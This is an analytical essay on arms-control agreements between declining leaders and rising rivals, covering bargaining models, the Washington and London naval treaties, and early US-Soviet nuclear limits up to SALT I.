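The treaty is good evidence that followers will accept an inferior position if they get enough in return. It is weaker evidence about a leader and its main rival, because it didn't limit the American or Soviet arsenals. Most of the states that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons were far weaker than either superpower, and they couldn't play one against the other. That advantage for the leaders may not last. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, worries that great-power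 rivalry is eroding the cooperation the treaty was built on. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* describes a related commercial problem, in which more countries can acquire what they need for a weapons programme when suppliers of nuclear technology compete instead of forming a cartel.

The treaty's duration mattered too. The original text required a majority of the members to decide after 25 years whether to make it permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states to get an extension without conditions. With a fixed extension, the non-nuclear states could have threatened to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear states failed to disarm. Making a limit permanent therefore favours the leader over a follower that accepted the limit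 in return for promises.

### Keeping a paid follower to its promise

The political scientist William Spaniel studied what he calls *butter-for-bombs* agreements, in which one state makes concessions to another so that it won't build nuclear weapons. The follower could take the concessions and build the weapons anyway, but according to Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), these deals can last if the leader keeps making concessions and the follower would have to spend heavily to build the weapons.

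For example, suppose a leader and a follower divide benefits worth 100 a year. The follower could get 30 without nuclear weapons and 50 with them, but the weapons would cost it 8 a year, leaving 42. If the leader gives it 45 each year as long as it doesn't build weapons, the follower does better by keeping the deal. The leader also does better, since it keeps 55 instead of 50. If the weapons cost 25 a year, the follower would lose by building them, and the leader wouldn't need to offer anything.

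If the weapons cost almost nothing, the leader would have to give up nearly 50 and would have little reason to make a deal. It might attack instead if the weapons would shift the balance far enough. A follower can therefore gain from a substantial cost, as long as it could still afford to build. Spaniel (2019) finds that when costs are in this middle range, declining states offer concessions immediately and rising states accept them.

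Such a deal might fail if the follower expects to later lose its ability to build, according to Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a summary of a talk by Spaniel. The leader would then have no reason to keep making concessions, so the follower may prefer to build while it can.

Timing also makes agreement difficult. Bas and Coe (2018) find that deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, with few in between. A late deal has to be more generous because the follower has more to give up, and the leader backs it by threatening immediate conflict instead of sanctions. But if the follower expects a generous offer later, it will refuse a modest one now and keep building.

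Iran is a possible example. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) quotes a former spokesman for Iran's nuclear negotiators, who said that in 2003, after the country's covert work was exposed, the negotiators sought to "obtain maximum concessions" in return for cooperation. The remark shows the appeal of bargaining with a programme that is already under way. It doesn't show that Iran built the programme to trade it away, since a negotiator has reasons to present a setback as a strategy. An early offer may preserve more of a leader's advantage, as the last section argued, but the follower has reason to wait if it thinks that progress will win it larger concessions.

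### Would a dissatisfied follower ever sign?

Trachtenberg sees no reason why Russia and China would accept meaningful limits on their military build-ups. He argues that the United States wants stability, meaning the world order it created after 1945, while Russia and China are building up their forces to help them replace that order. He also cites the strategist Colin Gray, who often said that arms control works best when states need it least. Britain and the United States, for example, could easily agree to limit their forces against each other, but they have no need to.

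This is a stronger form of Organski's point about dissatisfied challengers. If a follower is arming because it rejects its place in the world, a treaty that locks in that place would defeat its purpose in arming.

By Trachtenberg's own account of the Cold War, the Soviet Union signed agreements to hold back American technology and gain an advantage for itself, even though it was a dissatisfied power by his standards. A follower can sign without approving of the existing balance if it expects something worse without the agreement or thinks it can use the time well. It may even accept a pause because it wants to overturn the order later.

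Trachtenberg could answer that this is what makes such treaties dangerous. He says that agreements with adversaries are either impossible to conclude or unlikely to benefit the United States, and a treaty that helps a hostile follower catch up would be of the second kind. But to show that the 1972 treaty harmed the United States, he would have to compare it with what would have happened without it. He points to the Soviet build-up and repeated cheating. Those are real disadvantages, but in an unrestricted race the build-up might have been as large and the American defences more expensive.

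Rivals for world dominance can also want to avoid the same danger. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) examines three attempts at nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow. President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal to let each country fly over the other's territory failed, and a moratorium on nuclear tests lasted only from 1958 to 1961. The third, an understanding about nuclear sharing within NATO, succeeded and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers were still on opposite sides of a divided Germany when they agreed.

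As the objection holds, a dissatisfied follower will demand more in return for agreeing. A follower that badly wants a larger role will value relative strength more highly, and it will probably insist on a short agreement or an easy exit. It is less clear than Trachtenberg suggests that this describes China, since China has often favoured legal limits.

### A worked example

The following example, with invented numbers, shows when both sides can gain. The leader has 100 units of strength and the follower has 60, or 37.5 percent of the total. Both expect a race to bring them to 150 and 120, which would raise the follower's share to 44.4 percent. Each side would also lose money and other things it values by racing, a loss it considers equivalent to 5 percentage points of share.

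Racing is worth 39.4 to the follower after subtracting the cost, so the follower refuses a freeze, which would give it only 37.5. Racing is worth 50.6 to the leader (55.6 minus 5), so the leader will accept any agreement that gives the follower no more than 49.4 percent.

Any agreed follower share between 39.4 and 49.4 percent suits both sides. If the leader stayed at 100 units, for instance, the follower's ceiling could be between about 65 and 98 units. The range is 10 percentage points wide, equal to what the two sides save by not racing.

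The leader can't lock in its whole advantage here. At best, it can hold the follower to 39.4 percent instead of 44.4, a loss of share that cancels out everything the follower saves by not racing. The follower would accept a freeze with nothing added only if racing cost it at least 6.9 points, the whole increase in share that it expects from the race. If they split the savings evenly, the follower gets 44.4 percent, the same share it would have reached by racing, so the leader saves some money but locks in none of its advantage.

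Now suppose that racing carries a chance *p* of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing, and that they bear the cost of the race either way. The follower's value for racing becomes

(1 − *p*) × 44.4 − 5

which falls below 37.5 once *p* passes about 4.4 percent. Above that level, the follower accepts the freeze even though it still expects to gain ground if the race ends safely. The leader preferred the freeze from the start.

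Both sides' forecasts matter as well. The table gives the limits of what each would accept if one thing in the example changes.

| Change to the example | Smallest share the follower accepts | Largest follower share the leader accepts | Response to a freeze at 37.5% |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No change | 39.4% | 49.4% | Follower refuses |
| Both see a 10% chance of disaster | 35.0% | 55.0% | Both accept |
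| Follower expects 150 to 80 | 29.8% | 49.4% | Both accept |
| Leader expects 150 to 60 | 39.4% | 33.6% | Both refuse |

If only the leader sees the 10 percent chance of disaster, the range runs from 39.4 to 55 percent. The follower still refuses a freeze, so a leader that wants to lock in its advantage needs the follower to fear the race too. The leader is also willing to concede more, which gives Weisiger's negotiators a good reason to hide their eagerness.

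### What pays for the deal

When both sides share one forecast of the leader's decline, the leader's gain is the follower's loss, so a deal can benefit both only if there is another source of gain. In the basic example, the only such source is the saved cost of racing. Bas and Coe similarly conclude that a deal over nuclear programmes is possible only if the two sides would otherwise have a costly conflict. Avoiding a disaster can greatly increase these savings. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, the range of acceptable deals doubles from 10 points to 20.

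Side payments can persuade the follower to accept a freeze it would otherwise refuse. In the basic example, the freeze is worth 62.5 points to the leader and the race 50.6, so the leader would give up as much as 11.9 points to get the freeze. The follower needs only 1.9 to accept. A payment that takes as much from the leader as it gives the follower only divides the savings differently. But a security guarantee that gives the follower 4 points and takes 1 from the leader adds 3 points to what they can share.

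Both sides can also gain from a freeze when each expects less from the race than its rival expects it to get, a condition called *mutual pessimism*. If the follower expects the race to end at 150 to 80, its own share would be about 35 percent, while the leader still expects to hold about 56 percent. Their expected shares add up to only about 90 percent, so a freeze looks like a gain to both.

The last row of the table shows *mutual optimism*: the leader expects to hold 71 percent and the follower expects 44, about 116 in total. A deal without side payments is possible only if the two expected shares add up to no more than 100 plus the combined costs of racing, and here that limit is 110. So each side would rather race than accept any terms the other could offer. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made such optimism a well-known explanation for war in *The Causes of War* (1973).

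Mutual pessimism may not last, since the two forecasts can't both be right. If the follower signed because it expected to fall behind, and later discovers it could have caught up, it will want new terms. An honest exchange of information before signing could also end the pessimism by bringing the forecasts together. That would remove the extra room for a deal, though the same exchange would help two optimistic rivals whose forecasts had been too far apart for one.

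It is hard to tell what rivals really expect, because each side gets better terms by appearing confident. New technology can push rivals towards a deal or away from one. It may convince them that they are heading for stalemate, as Gerard Smith believed, but *To Arms Control or Not* points out that it can also make their forces very hard to compare. The rivals may then be unable to agree on a fair ratio.

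The example has only one final date, but a real limit could change over time. In Chadefaux's model, a follower that cares about the future can concede more at first because it expects to get more later as it grows, while one that wants its share immediately may refuse. A limit that gradually loosens could therefore suit a patient follower and a leader that cares most about the next few years. Chadefaux warns that outsiders can't easily observe how much a government values the future, so they could easily explain any outcome this way afterwards.

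The example also assumes that both sides keep their word, although the commitment problem gives a declining leader reason to doubt this. Cheating would reduce the value of every deal in the table, and inspections would use up some of the savings.

### Conditions to test

If a declining leader and a follower really did agree on a limit for the reasons in this argument, the historical record should show most of the following:

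1. The leader privately expected to lose relative strength without a limit, and did not expect a decisive win soon.
2. The follower preferred the terms to the race it expected, for at least one of the four reasons above.
3. Saved costs, avoided danger and side payments were large enough to make up for the share that the follower gave up, unless the follower was more pessimistic than the leader believed.
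4. The two sides were not so optimistic that both preferred to race.
5. The limit covered whatever was causing the leader to lose ground.
6. Each side could detect cheating early enough to respond.

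## Naval limits from 1899 to 1936

Before nuclear weapons, the great powers competed most visibly in battleships. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so each navy could roughly predict its rivals' fleets three or four years ahead. Officials also wrote down their forecasts, which makes this a good period for testing whether leading powers that expect to decline seek limits. Several governments made offers that their rivals refused, and these refusals are as useful for the test as the treaties.

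### Offers that failed before 1914

In 1898 the Russian army was short of money and behind in artillery. France and Germany were buying faster-firing field guns, the best of which absorbed their own recoil so the crew could fire again without re-aiming. Russia's war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary, which was also behind, agree not to buy such guns for ten years. Other ministers turned this into a general peace conference, which met at The Hague in 1899. There Russia proposed that governments stop enlarging their armies and military budgets for five years, and their naval budgets for three.

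Germany led the opposition. Its military delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, denied that military spending was crushing German taxpayers. He argued that troop numbers were a poor measure of an army's strength, which also depended on railways, fortresses, reserves and length of service. Under a freeze on troop numbers, Russia could still have laid railways to bring its larger army to the German border sooner. Germany was richer than Russia and ahead of it in artillery, so it had little reason to stop arming. The conference declared limits on military spending desirable but set none. According to *Arms Control and Arms Race*, the Hague conventions did ban some weapons, such as dum-dum bullets and bombs dropped from balloons.

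Russia wanted a freeze because it expected to fall further behind. That motive gets a follower nowhere if the leader expects to stay ahead.

Britain had the world's strongest navy when it proposed limits to Germany in 1906 and 1907. Its new Liberal government wanted money for social reform, so it trimmed its battleship programme and offered to trim further if others did the same at the second Hague conference. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told parliament that Germany would take no part in such a discussion.

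His refusal followed from the plan of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office. Tirpitz wanted a fleet so large that Britain, even if it won a war, would lose too many ships to face its other rivals. Until the fleet reached that size, it would alarm Britain without deterring it, a period Tirpitz called the danger zone. A freeze in 1907 would have left Germany there permanently. Britain had also just launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it devalued all earlier ones, including Britain's own large stock, so Germany could now compete from a more even start.

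In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany was willing to slow its warship building if Britain promised to stay neutral in a war on the continent. Britain refused, because neutrality would have left France exposed and hurt Britain more than the German ships did.

Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Royal Navy, proposed a "naval holiday" that year and again in 1913. If Germany dropped the three capital ships it planned to start in 1913, he said, Britain would drop five. (Capital ships were battleships and battle cruisers, the core of a fleet.) That ratio was close to the 16 to 10 that Churchill wanted to keep, so the holiday would have saved money without changing the balance much. Tirpitz objected that in a year without orders, German shipyards would lose their skilled workers, and that the pause would break up a building schedule that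 parliament might never restore. British yards could fill the gap with foreign orders. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies.

Britain kept its lead anyway by outbuilding Germany, which began putting more of its money into the army. British ministers had tried to lock in their advantage by agreement, but it turned out that they could defend it by racing. Germany had held out for a political concession and still hoped to gain by building.

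### Three navies that couldn't count on their money

After the First World War, three of the victors began competing to build warships. According to Thomas Buckley's chapter in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), the United States had begun a programme in 1916 that included sixteen capital ships, and fifteen of them were still unfinished in the autumn of 1921. Japan had an "eight-eight" plan for eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Britain had cancelled three large ships at the end of the war, hoping that the Americans would slow down too. They didn't, and by early 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to start building again.

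Buckley estimates that if all three countries had completed their programmes, their capital-ship tonnage in 1928 would have been in a ratio of about 10 for the United States to 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan. But funding was doubtful in all three countries. American voters wanted lower taxes, and Senator William Borah had proposed that the three powers halve their building programmes. President Warren Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay to finish the ships, let alone run them.

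Harding had campaigned for a big navy, and a conference could help him whether it succeeded or failed. In his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, John Maurer quotes the president telling a friendly journalist that he would talk "sweetly and patiently" at first, but that if the other powers refused, the United States would race. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, expected Britain and Japan to refuse, which would have given Congress a reason to pay for the ships.

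Britain's position was worse than its navy's size suggested. It owed the United States a huge war debt, and the Admiralty projected that the Americans could stay ahead in an all-out competition. Admiral John Jellicoe, sent around the world to survey the empire's needs, recommended a Pacific fleet of sixteen capital ships, which would have cost £14 million a year to run. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, defined Britain's aim as "to keep what we have obtained". Even so, British leaders did not regard decline as inevitable. Maurer reports that David Lloyd George, the prime minister, said he would pawn his shirt before letting America dominate the seas.

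### What the treaty fixed

The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 with a proposal that surprised the other delegations. The United States, Britain and Japan would abandon the capital ships they were building or planning, scrap some of their older ones, and start no more for ten years. Britain and the United States would have equal tonnage in capital ships, and Japan would have three tons for every five that each of them had.

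The Five-Power Treaty of February 1922 kept this ratio and added France and Italy. The capital-ship figures below come from the official British text, published by the foreign ministry, FCDO (1924). They are the limits on each country's fleet once it had replaced its old ships.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Relative size | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
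| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

The building halt had exceptions. Japan had nearly finished the battleship *Mutsu* and insisted on keeping it, so the United States completed two extra ships and Britain built two new ones. Building new ships suited the British Admiralty, which had feared that its shipyards would lose the ability to build battleships during a ten-year halt.

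The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. France, angry at its small share of capital ships, would accept the treaty only if it left smaller vessels unlimited. The British delegates were relieved, because they had instructions, unknown to the other delegations, not to restrict Britain's cruisers.

There were no inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think the capital-ship limits worked because spies could check compliance.

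### Why Japan took 60 percent

Japan's navy had asked for 70 percent of American strength, and the dispute over the last ten percentage points nearly broke up the conference. Both navies used a similar rule, that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of the Japanese fleet if Japan had 70 percent, and 1.67 times if Japan had 60 percent. On paper, an American attack would therefore fail at the first ratio and succeed at the second. According to 1914-1918-online, the Japanese estimate was basically consistent with the American one, which is why the Americans wanted a 40 percent margin.

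Hughes said that he was only recording the existing balance. In a telegram published by the U.S. State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that if unfinished ships were counted in proportion to how complete they were, Japan's strength was closer to 50 percent of America's than to 60, so a ratio of six to ten was "very liberal". A Japanese official could have answered that the offer looked harsh if strength was measured at a later date, since the full building programmes would have brought Japan to 90 percent.

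Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, didn't believe in the 90 percent. He had designed the eight-eight plan himself and was the first to see that Japan could never pay for it. Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, based on Japanese naval records, quotes him telling a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". He thought that national defence depended on industry and commerce, and that its essence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. He also saw that mutual cuts would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

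Katō Tomosaburō and his chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, who was not related to him, both expected Japan to lose a long naval race with the United States. Tomosaburō therefore wanted to prevent the race, but Kanji wanted to be ready to win a short war. Kanji argued that the United States could manage with a small peacetime navy because it could turn its factories to war production once fighting started, while Japan needed its ships in advance. He also held that a sovereign country was entitled to equality, so accepting 70 percent of American strength was already a concession.

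Katō Tomosaburō overruled him. According to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from Japan's official archive, Katō agreed in principle because of the cost and relations with America, then proposed a limit on naval bases in return. Article XIX of the treaty, in the text given by HistoryCentral, accordingly kept fortifications and naval bases in certain Pacific territories as they were. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, though it could develop Hawaii, and Britain could still build up Singapore.

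Katō had thought these bases mattered more than small differences in the ratio. Without them the American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan, whatever its size. Limiting the fortifications was a side payment that required little sacrifice from the Americans and British, because neither government wanted to pay for them.

### The decoded cables

Unknown to the Japanese, Hughes had an advantage in these talks because Herbert Yardley, who ran a secret American codebreaking office in New York, was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. On 2 December 1921 his staff decoded a cable that Tokyo had sent four days earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo used the cable to tell Katō to avoid a clash with Britain and America and to authorise him, if pressed, to accept 60 percent. Yardley printed a fuller version in *The American Black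 Chamber* (1931), in which Katō was to try for 65 percent first and, if he had to accept 60, to seek a guarantee that the Pacific defences would stay as they were.

Yardley said that stud poker is not very difficult "after you see your opponent's hole card", but Hughes may not have needed the decoded cables. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, finds that Hughes used them more to confirm decisions he had already made, and that his plan changed little during the talks. The telegram to Tokyo supports this, since Hughes was already calling the 60 percent ratio essential in November, before anyone had decoded the instruction. The cables may have kept him from compromising at 65 percent. They don't explain why Japan was willing to sign at all, because Asada shows that Katō decided to accept the American proposal almost as soon as he heard it.

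### Who was the declining leader?

Britain had been the leading naval power for over a century, but it faced falling to third place. Its share of world exports fell from 15.4 percent in 1913 to 11.8 percent in 1929, while the American share rose from 12.4 to 16 percent. British ministers privately expected to lose ground, disliked the cost of an arms race and sought a naval limit several times before they got one. In 1919 Lloyd George threatened to withhold support for the League of Nations unless President Woodrow Wilson accepted a deal that preserved British naval supremacy, but Wilson refused.

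By 1921 Britain could no longer achieve naval supremacy, so it settled for parity in capital ships and the freedom to build as many cruisers as it wanted. It also gave up the Japanese alliance, which the Americans disliked. This was a limited lock-in, giving Britain equality with a country that could have overtaken it and a large margin over everyone else. The historian Corelli Barnett thought it a terrible bargain and believed Britain should have kept the alliance and built more ships. Maurer doubts that a race with the United States would have made Britain safer, and the Admiralty's own projections support his view.

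The United States does not fit the pattern of a declining leader. Its economy and its potential strength at sea were both growing, and it gave up the chance to have the most powerful fleet in the world. It looks like a declining leader only in the forecast where Japan completes its whole programme and reaches 90 percent, and many Americans doubted that Japan could afford to. The administration worried mainly that Congress would not fund its own ships. Hughes gave up ships he might never have got in exchange for limits on ships his rivals might have built. In practice his position was much like a declining leader's, because a country with the means to win a race may still expect to lose ground if its legislature won't pay.

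Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 because it expected to fall further behind without it, not because Katō Tomosaburō, its chief delegate, wanted time to catch up. The American, British and Japanese governments all had doubts about what they could afford, and this shared pessimism was part of why they agreed to the treaty.

In *Calculated Risks* (1987), Bruce Berkowitz argued that domestic politics would have stopped the battleship race anyway and that the treaty may have been irrelevant. Maurer replies that almost nobody thought so at the time. The American navy's General Board insisted on completing the 1916 ships, Britain was resigned to building at least eight of its own, and most informed observers expected an agreement that would permit a large build-up. Maurer is persuasive about what officials expected. It is harder to say whether Congress would have paid for the ships,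 and his own evidence shows that Harding worried about this.

### Cruisers, submarines and the London treaty

The competition soon moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. Cruisers could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and within a few years Britain and Japan had large cruiser programmes under way. According to the U.S. Navy, the treaty also left the navies with much unused carrier tonnage, while their battleship allowances were mostly full. The United States turned two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Hedley Bull later cited these side effects as a warning to American and Soviet negotiators, according to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer.

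Japanese planners used ship types not covered by the ratio to make up for Japan's smaller share. Large submarines, and later heavy cruisers, would wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the main battle. If they sank about one American ship in seven, Japan would have 70 percent of the American fleet's strength instead of 60. The navy also trained intensively at night, and in August 1927 two collisions during one of these drills caused 120 casualties.

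By 1930 Japan had 74 percent of American strength in the smaller classes of warship, and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers. This was partly because Congress kept naval spending at around $350 million a year through the 1920s and didn't fund a fleet up to the treaty's limits. Katō Tomosaburō's aim in signing the treaty had not been to catch up, but his successors narrowed the gap in the ships that it left out.

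A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to extend the limits to these ships. Britain said it needed 50 to 70 cruisers to protect its empire, and the Americans wanted equality at a much lower level. Japan's delegates were ready to accept 65 percent in cruisers and destroyers, but the navy in Tokyo told them to withdraw the offer.

In the London treaty of 1930, the five powers agreed to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on smaller warships. Japan was allowed just under 70 percent of the American tonnage in these ships overall, and equality in submarines. Its formal limit in heavy cruisers was 60 percent, but the United States promised to delay building three of its own, which would keep Japan above 70 percent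 until 1936. Britain insisted on a clause that let the three powers build more if France or Italy, which had refused these limits, grew too strong.

This was a generous offer by American standards, and it split the Japanese navy. Katō Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, said it gave Japan the crust of a pie without the filling. The submarine limit, 52,700 tons instead of the 78,000 he wanted, would cripple the plan to wear down the American fleet. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, forced the treaty through, and an assassin shot him that November. Over the next few years a new navy minister pushed out the officers who had supported limits.

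Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. It attended a last conference in London but walked out when the others refused it equality. Japan left because the navy's leadership and the country's aims in China had changed, not because its leaders had discovered that they could win a building race. As late as 1928, a navy committee had judged the treaty "on the whole advantageous" because Japan was so much weaker than Britain and America. After its army seized Manchuria in 1931, Japan had less interest in a settlement designed to keep East Asia as it was.

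Katō Tomosaburō's forecast proved correct. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the American navy by about 70 percent. Japanese planners calculated that their fleet would fall from about 70 percent of American strength to around 30 percent by 1944, and some cited this as a reason to attack at once. Pessimism about keeping up with the United States had led Japan to sign the 1922 treaty, and without a treaty it became a motive for preventive war.

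### A ratio that let Germany build

In June 1935 Britain made a separate deal with Nazi Germany, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which allowed Germany a fleet of 35 percent of British tonnage. Germany could have 45 percent of British tonnage in submarines, and eventually 100 percent if it gave notice. The overall limit of 35 percent was far better for Britain than the 16-to-10 ratio Churchill had sought in 1912, which would have left Germany at about 62 percent.

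A ratio only restrains a follower that has reached it or soon will, so the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 worked very differently from the Washington ratio. Japan had to stop building in 1922 to meet its limit, while Germany in 1935 was far below its own because the Treaty of Versailles had restricted it to six battleships of no more than 10,000 tons each and no submarines. The agreement allowed Germany 35 percent of Britain's capital-ship allowance, or about 184,000 tons, three times what Versailles permitted. This let Germany build as fast as its shipyards could manage for several years.

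British officials accepted the 35 percent ceiling partly because Hitler had already rejected the Versailles limits and they expected him to build with or without permission. The ceiling would also let the Royal Navy send a fleet to the Far East and still guard against Germany. Joseph Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), adds that the Admiralty hoped to steer Germany towards a conventional fleet of battleships and cruisers, which Britain knew how to defeat, and away from one designed to raid British trade. Germany benefited because the agreement ended its legal inferiority at sea and caused a quarrel between Britain and France, which Britain had not consulted. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, before his navy had reached 35 percent.

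Britain in 1935 was a leading naval power that feared decline, and it set a limit that would have preserved its advantage if Germany had kept to it. But the limit restricted Germany least when Germany was weakest, and Germany left when it no longer found the arrangement useful.

### What historians make of the limits

Judgements of the Washington treaty have followed the politics of the day. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May writes that commentators praised it as a bold success in the 1920s, then cited it as an example of wishful thinking in the 1930s, when Japan was expanding by force. During the Cold War, both supporters and opponents of nuclear treaties used it as evidence.

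Robert Gordon Kaufman argues in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) that limits of this kind put democracies at a disadvantage, because voters and legislators treated the treaties as a reason to spend less than the treaties allowed, while Japan built almost everything it could. The American record in the 1920s supports his claim about spending, but it is less clear that the treaties caused the low spending, since Congress had been reluctant to pay for ships before the treaties.

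Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) is more favourable. She thinks the Washington limits worked because they were part of a political settlement. Alongside the naval treaty, the powers agreed to consult over disputes in the Pacific and to respect China's independence, and Japan withdrew from the Chinese province of Shandong. At later conferences, the powers left such questions out and argued about ships. Buckley agrees that this was the great mistake of the later talks, but he doubts that the Americans ever meant to create a lasting system. He says they saw the conference as a way to solve a few specific problems at a convenient moment.

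If Goldman is right, the ratio could last only as long as Japan accepted the settlement in China. The timing fits, because the naval limits held through a decade of cruiser building and anger among admirals but broke down after Japan conquered Manchuria. However, the Depression and the change of leadership in Tokyo came in the same few years, and their effects are difficult to separate.

Historians also do not know how much money the treaty saved. Buckley points out that the American naval budget hardly changed in the 1920s, and that the United States had to replace the missing battleships in the late 1930s at a slightly higher cost, although the new ships were better. Britain and Japan probably saved more relative to their means.

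Maurer credits the Washington treaty with preventing a cold war between Britain and the United States. But he argues that by the mid-1930s, Japan's refusal to accept limits should have led both countries to build up their navies, and that they lost time they needed for rearmament by trying to save the ratios.

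## Nuclear limits between the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and kept a large lead in bombers, missiles and warheads for more than fifteen years after that. In that time, American governments made several proposals that would have preserved this lead, and the Soviet Union rejected them. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, by which time the Soviets had more missile launchers.

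### Proposals from a position of strength

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would control uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted disarmament to come first. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that Gromyko had proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks.

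Either order would have left one side exposed for a time. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. According to OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the United States was rapidly demobilising its army, saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat and refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the plan that October as a way to maintain the American monopoly. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, and the plan was never carried out.

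Maurer counts the Baruch Plan as the first American attempt to preserve a nuclear lead through arms control. The Americans knew they would lose their monopoly, because the government report on which Baruch based his plan described it as temporary. But the plan would eventually have taken away their bombs too, so it wouldn't simply have frozen their lead. Fairer terms might also have failed. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

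In January 1964, President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of their strategic delivery vehicles (long-range bombers and missiles) and of their defences against them. According to figures that Richard Nixon later gave Congress, the United States had 934 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in mid-1965 and the Soviet Union had 224. A freeze at those levels would have fixed a ratio of about four to one.

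The Soviet government objected that Johnson was offering inspection without disarmament. Another, simpler reason to refuse was that it could catch up. By the end of 1970, according to Nixon's figures, the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 1,290. Maurer adds that Soviet leaders felt humiliated by the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and were afterwards unwilling to sign anything that enshrined an American advantage in numbers. The Soviet build-up was expensive, but it could erase a four-to-one disadvantage in six years, and it is hard to think of a payment that would have persuaded the Soviet Union to accept that disadvantage permanently.

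### The test bans

The two countries' main nuclear agreement in this period was the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere. Maurer says the Eisenhower administration had wanted a ban to stop the Soviets from catching up in test data, which was especially useful for making warheads small enough for missiles. In his view, the treaty became possible only after the Soviets had caught up in atmospheric testing.

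Which side was ahead in testing depends on the measure. By Bull's count, the Americans had still carried out about twice as many tests in total. But the Soviets had held very large test series in 1961 and 1962, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and presumably had less to learn from another round.

Both superpowers also wanted to prevent West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Cameron describes an implicit bargain behind the treaty, in which West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviets would leave West Berlin alone. The test ban helped because a country that signed it would find it much harder to develop a weapon. This shared interest could explain the treaty even if the Soviets were still some way behind in testing.

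France and China, which had refused to sign in 1963, behaved much as one would expect from Maurer's account. France finished its last series of tests in the Pacific in January 1996, and China carried out its last test that July. Both signed a ban on all nuclear tests in September.

### What each side feared about missile defence

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles.

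Each government had a reason to want limits on the other's missile defences. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the missiles an enemy had left after a surprise attack. If one side lost 900 of its 1,000 missiles to a first strike, its rival would need to intercept only the other 100. So each government worried that the other's defences would make striking first more attractive, and it could respond by building more missiles.

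Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had proposed limits on ABM systems in the mid-1960s. They were already paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and they feared that conservatives would punish them if they held back without a Soviet promise to do the same. The Soviets refused at first, but changed their minds partly because their own engineers were failing. According to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a Soviet scientific committee decided in October 1967 that a planned national missile defence, called Avrora, was not feasible. After the first round of talks in 1969, Moscow concluded that it had no prospect of building a large-scale system that worked. It was better off limiting the American one, since it expected to fall further behind in a race.

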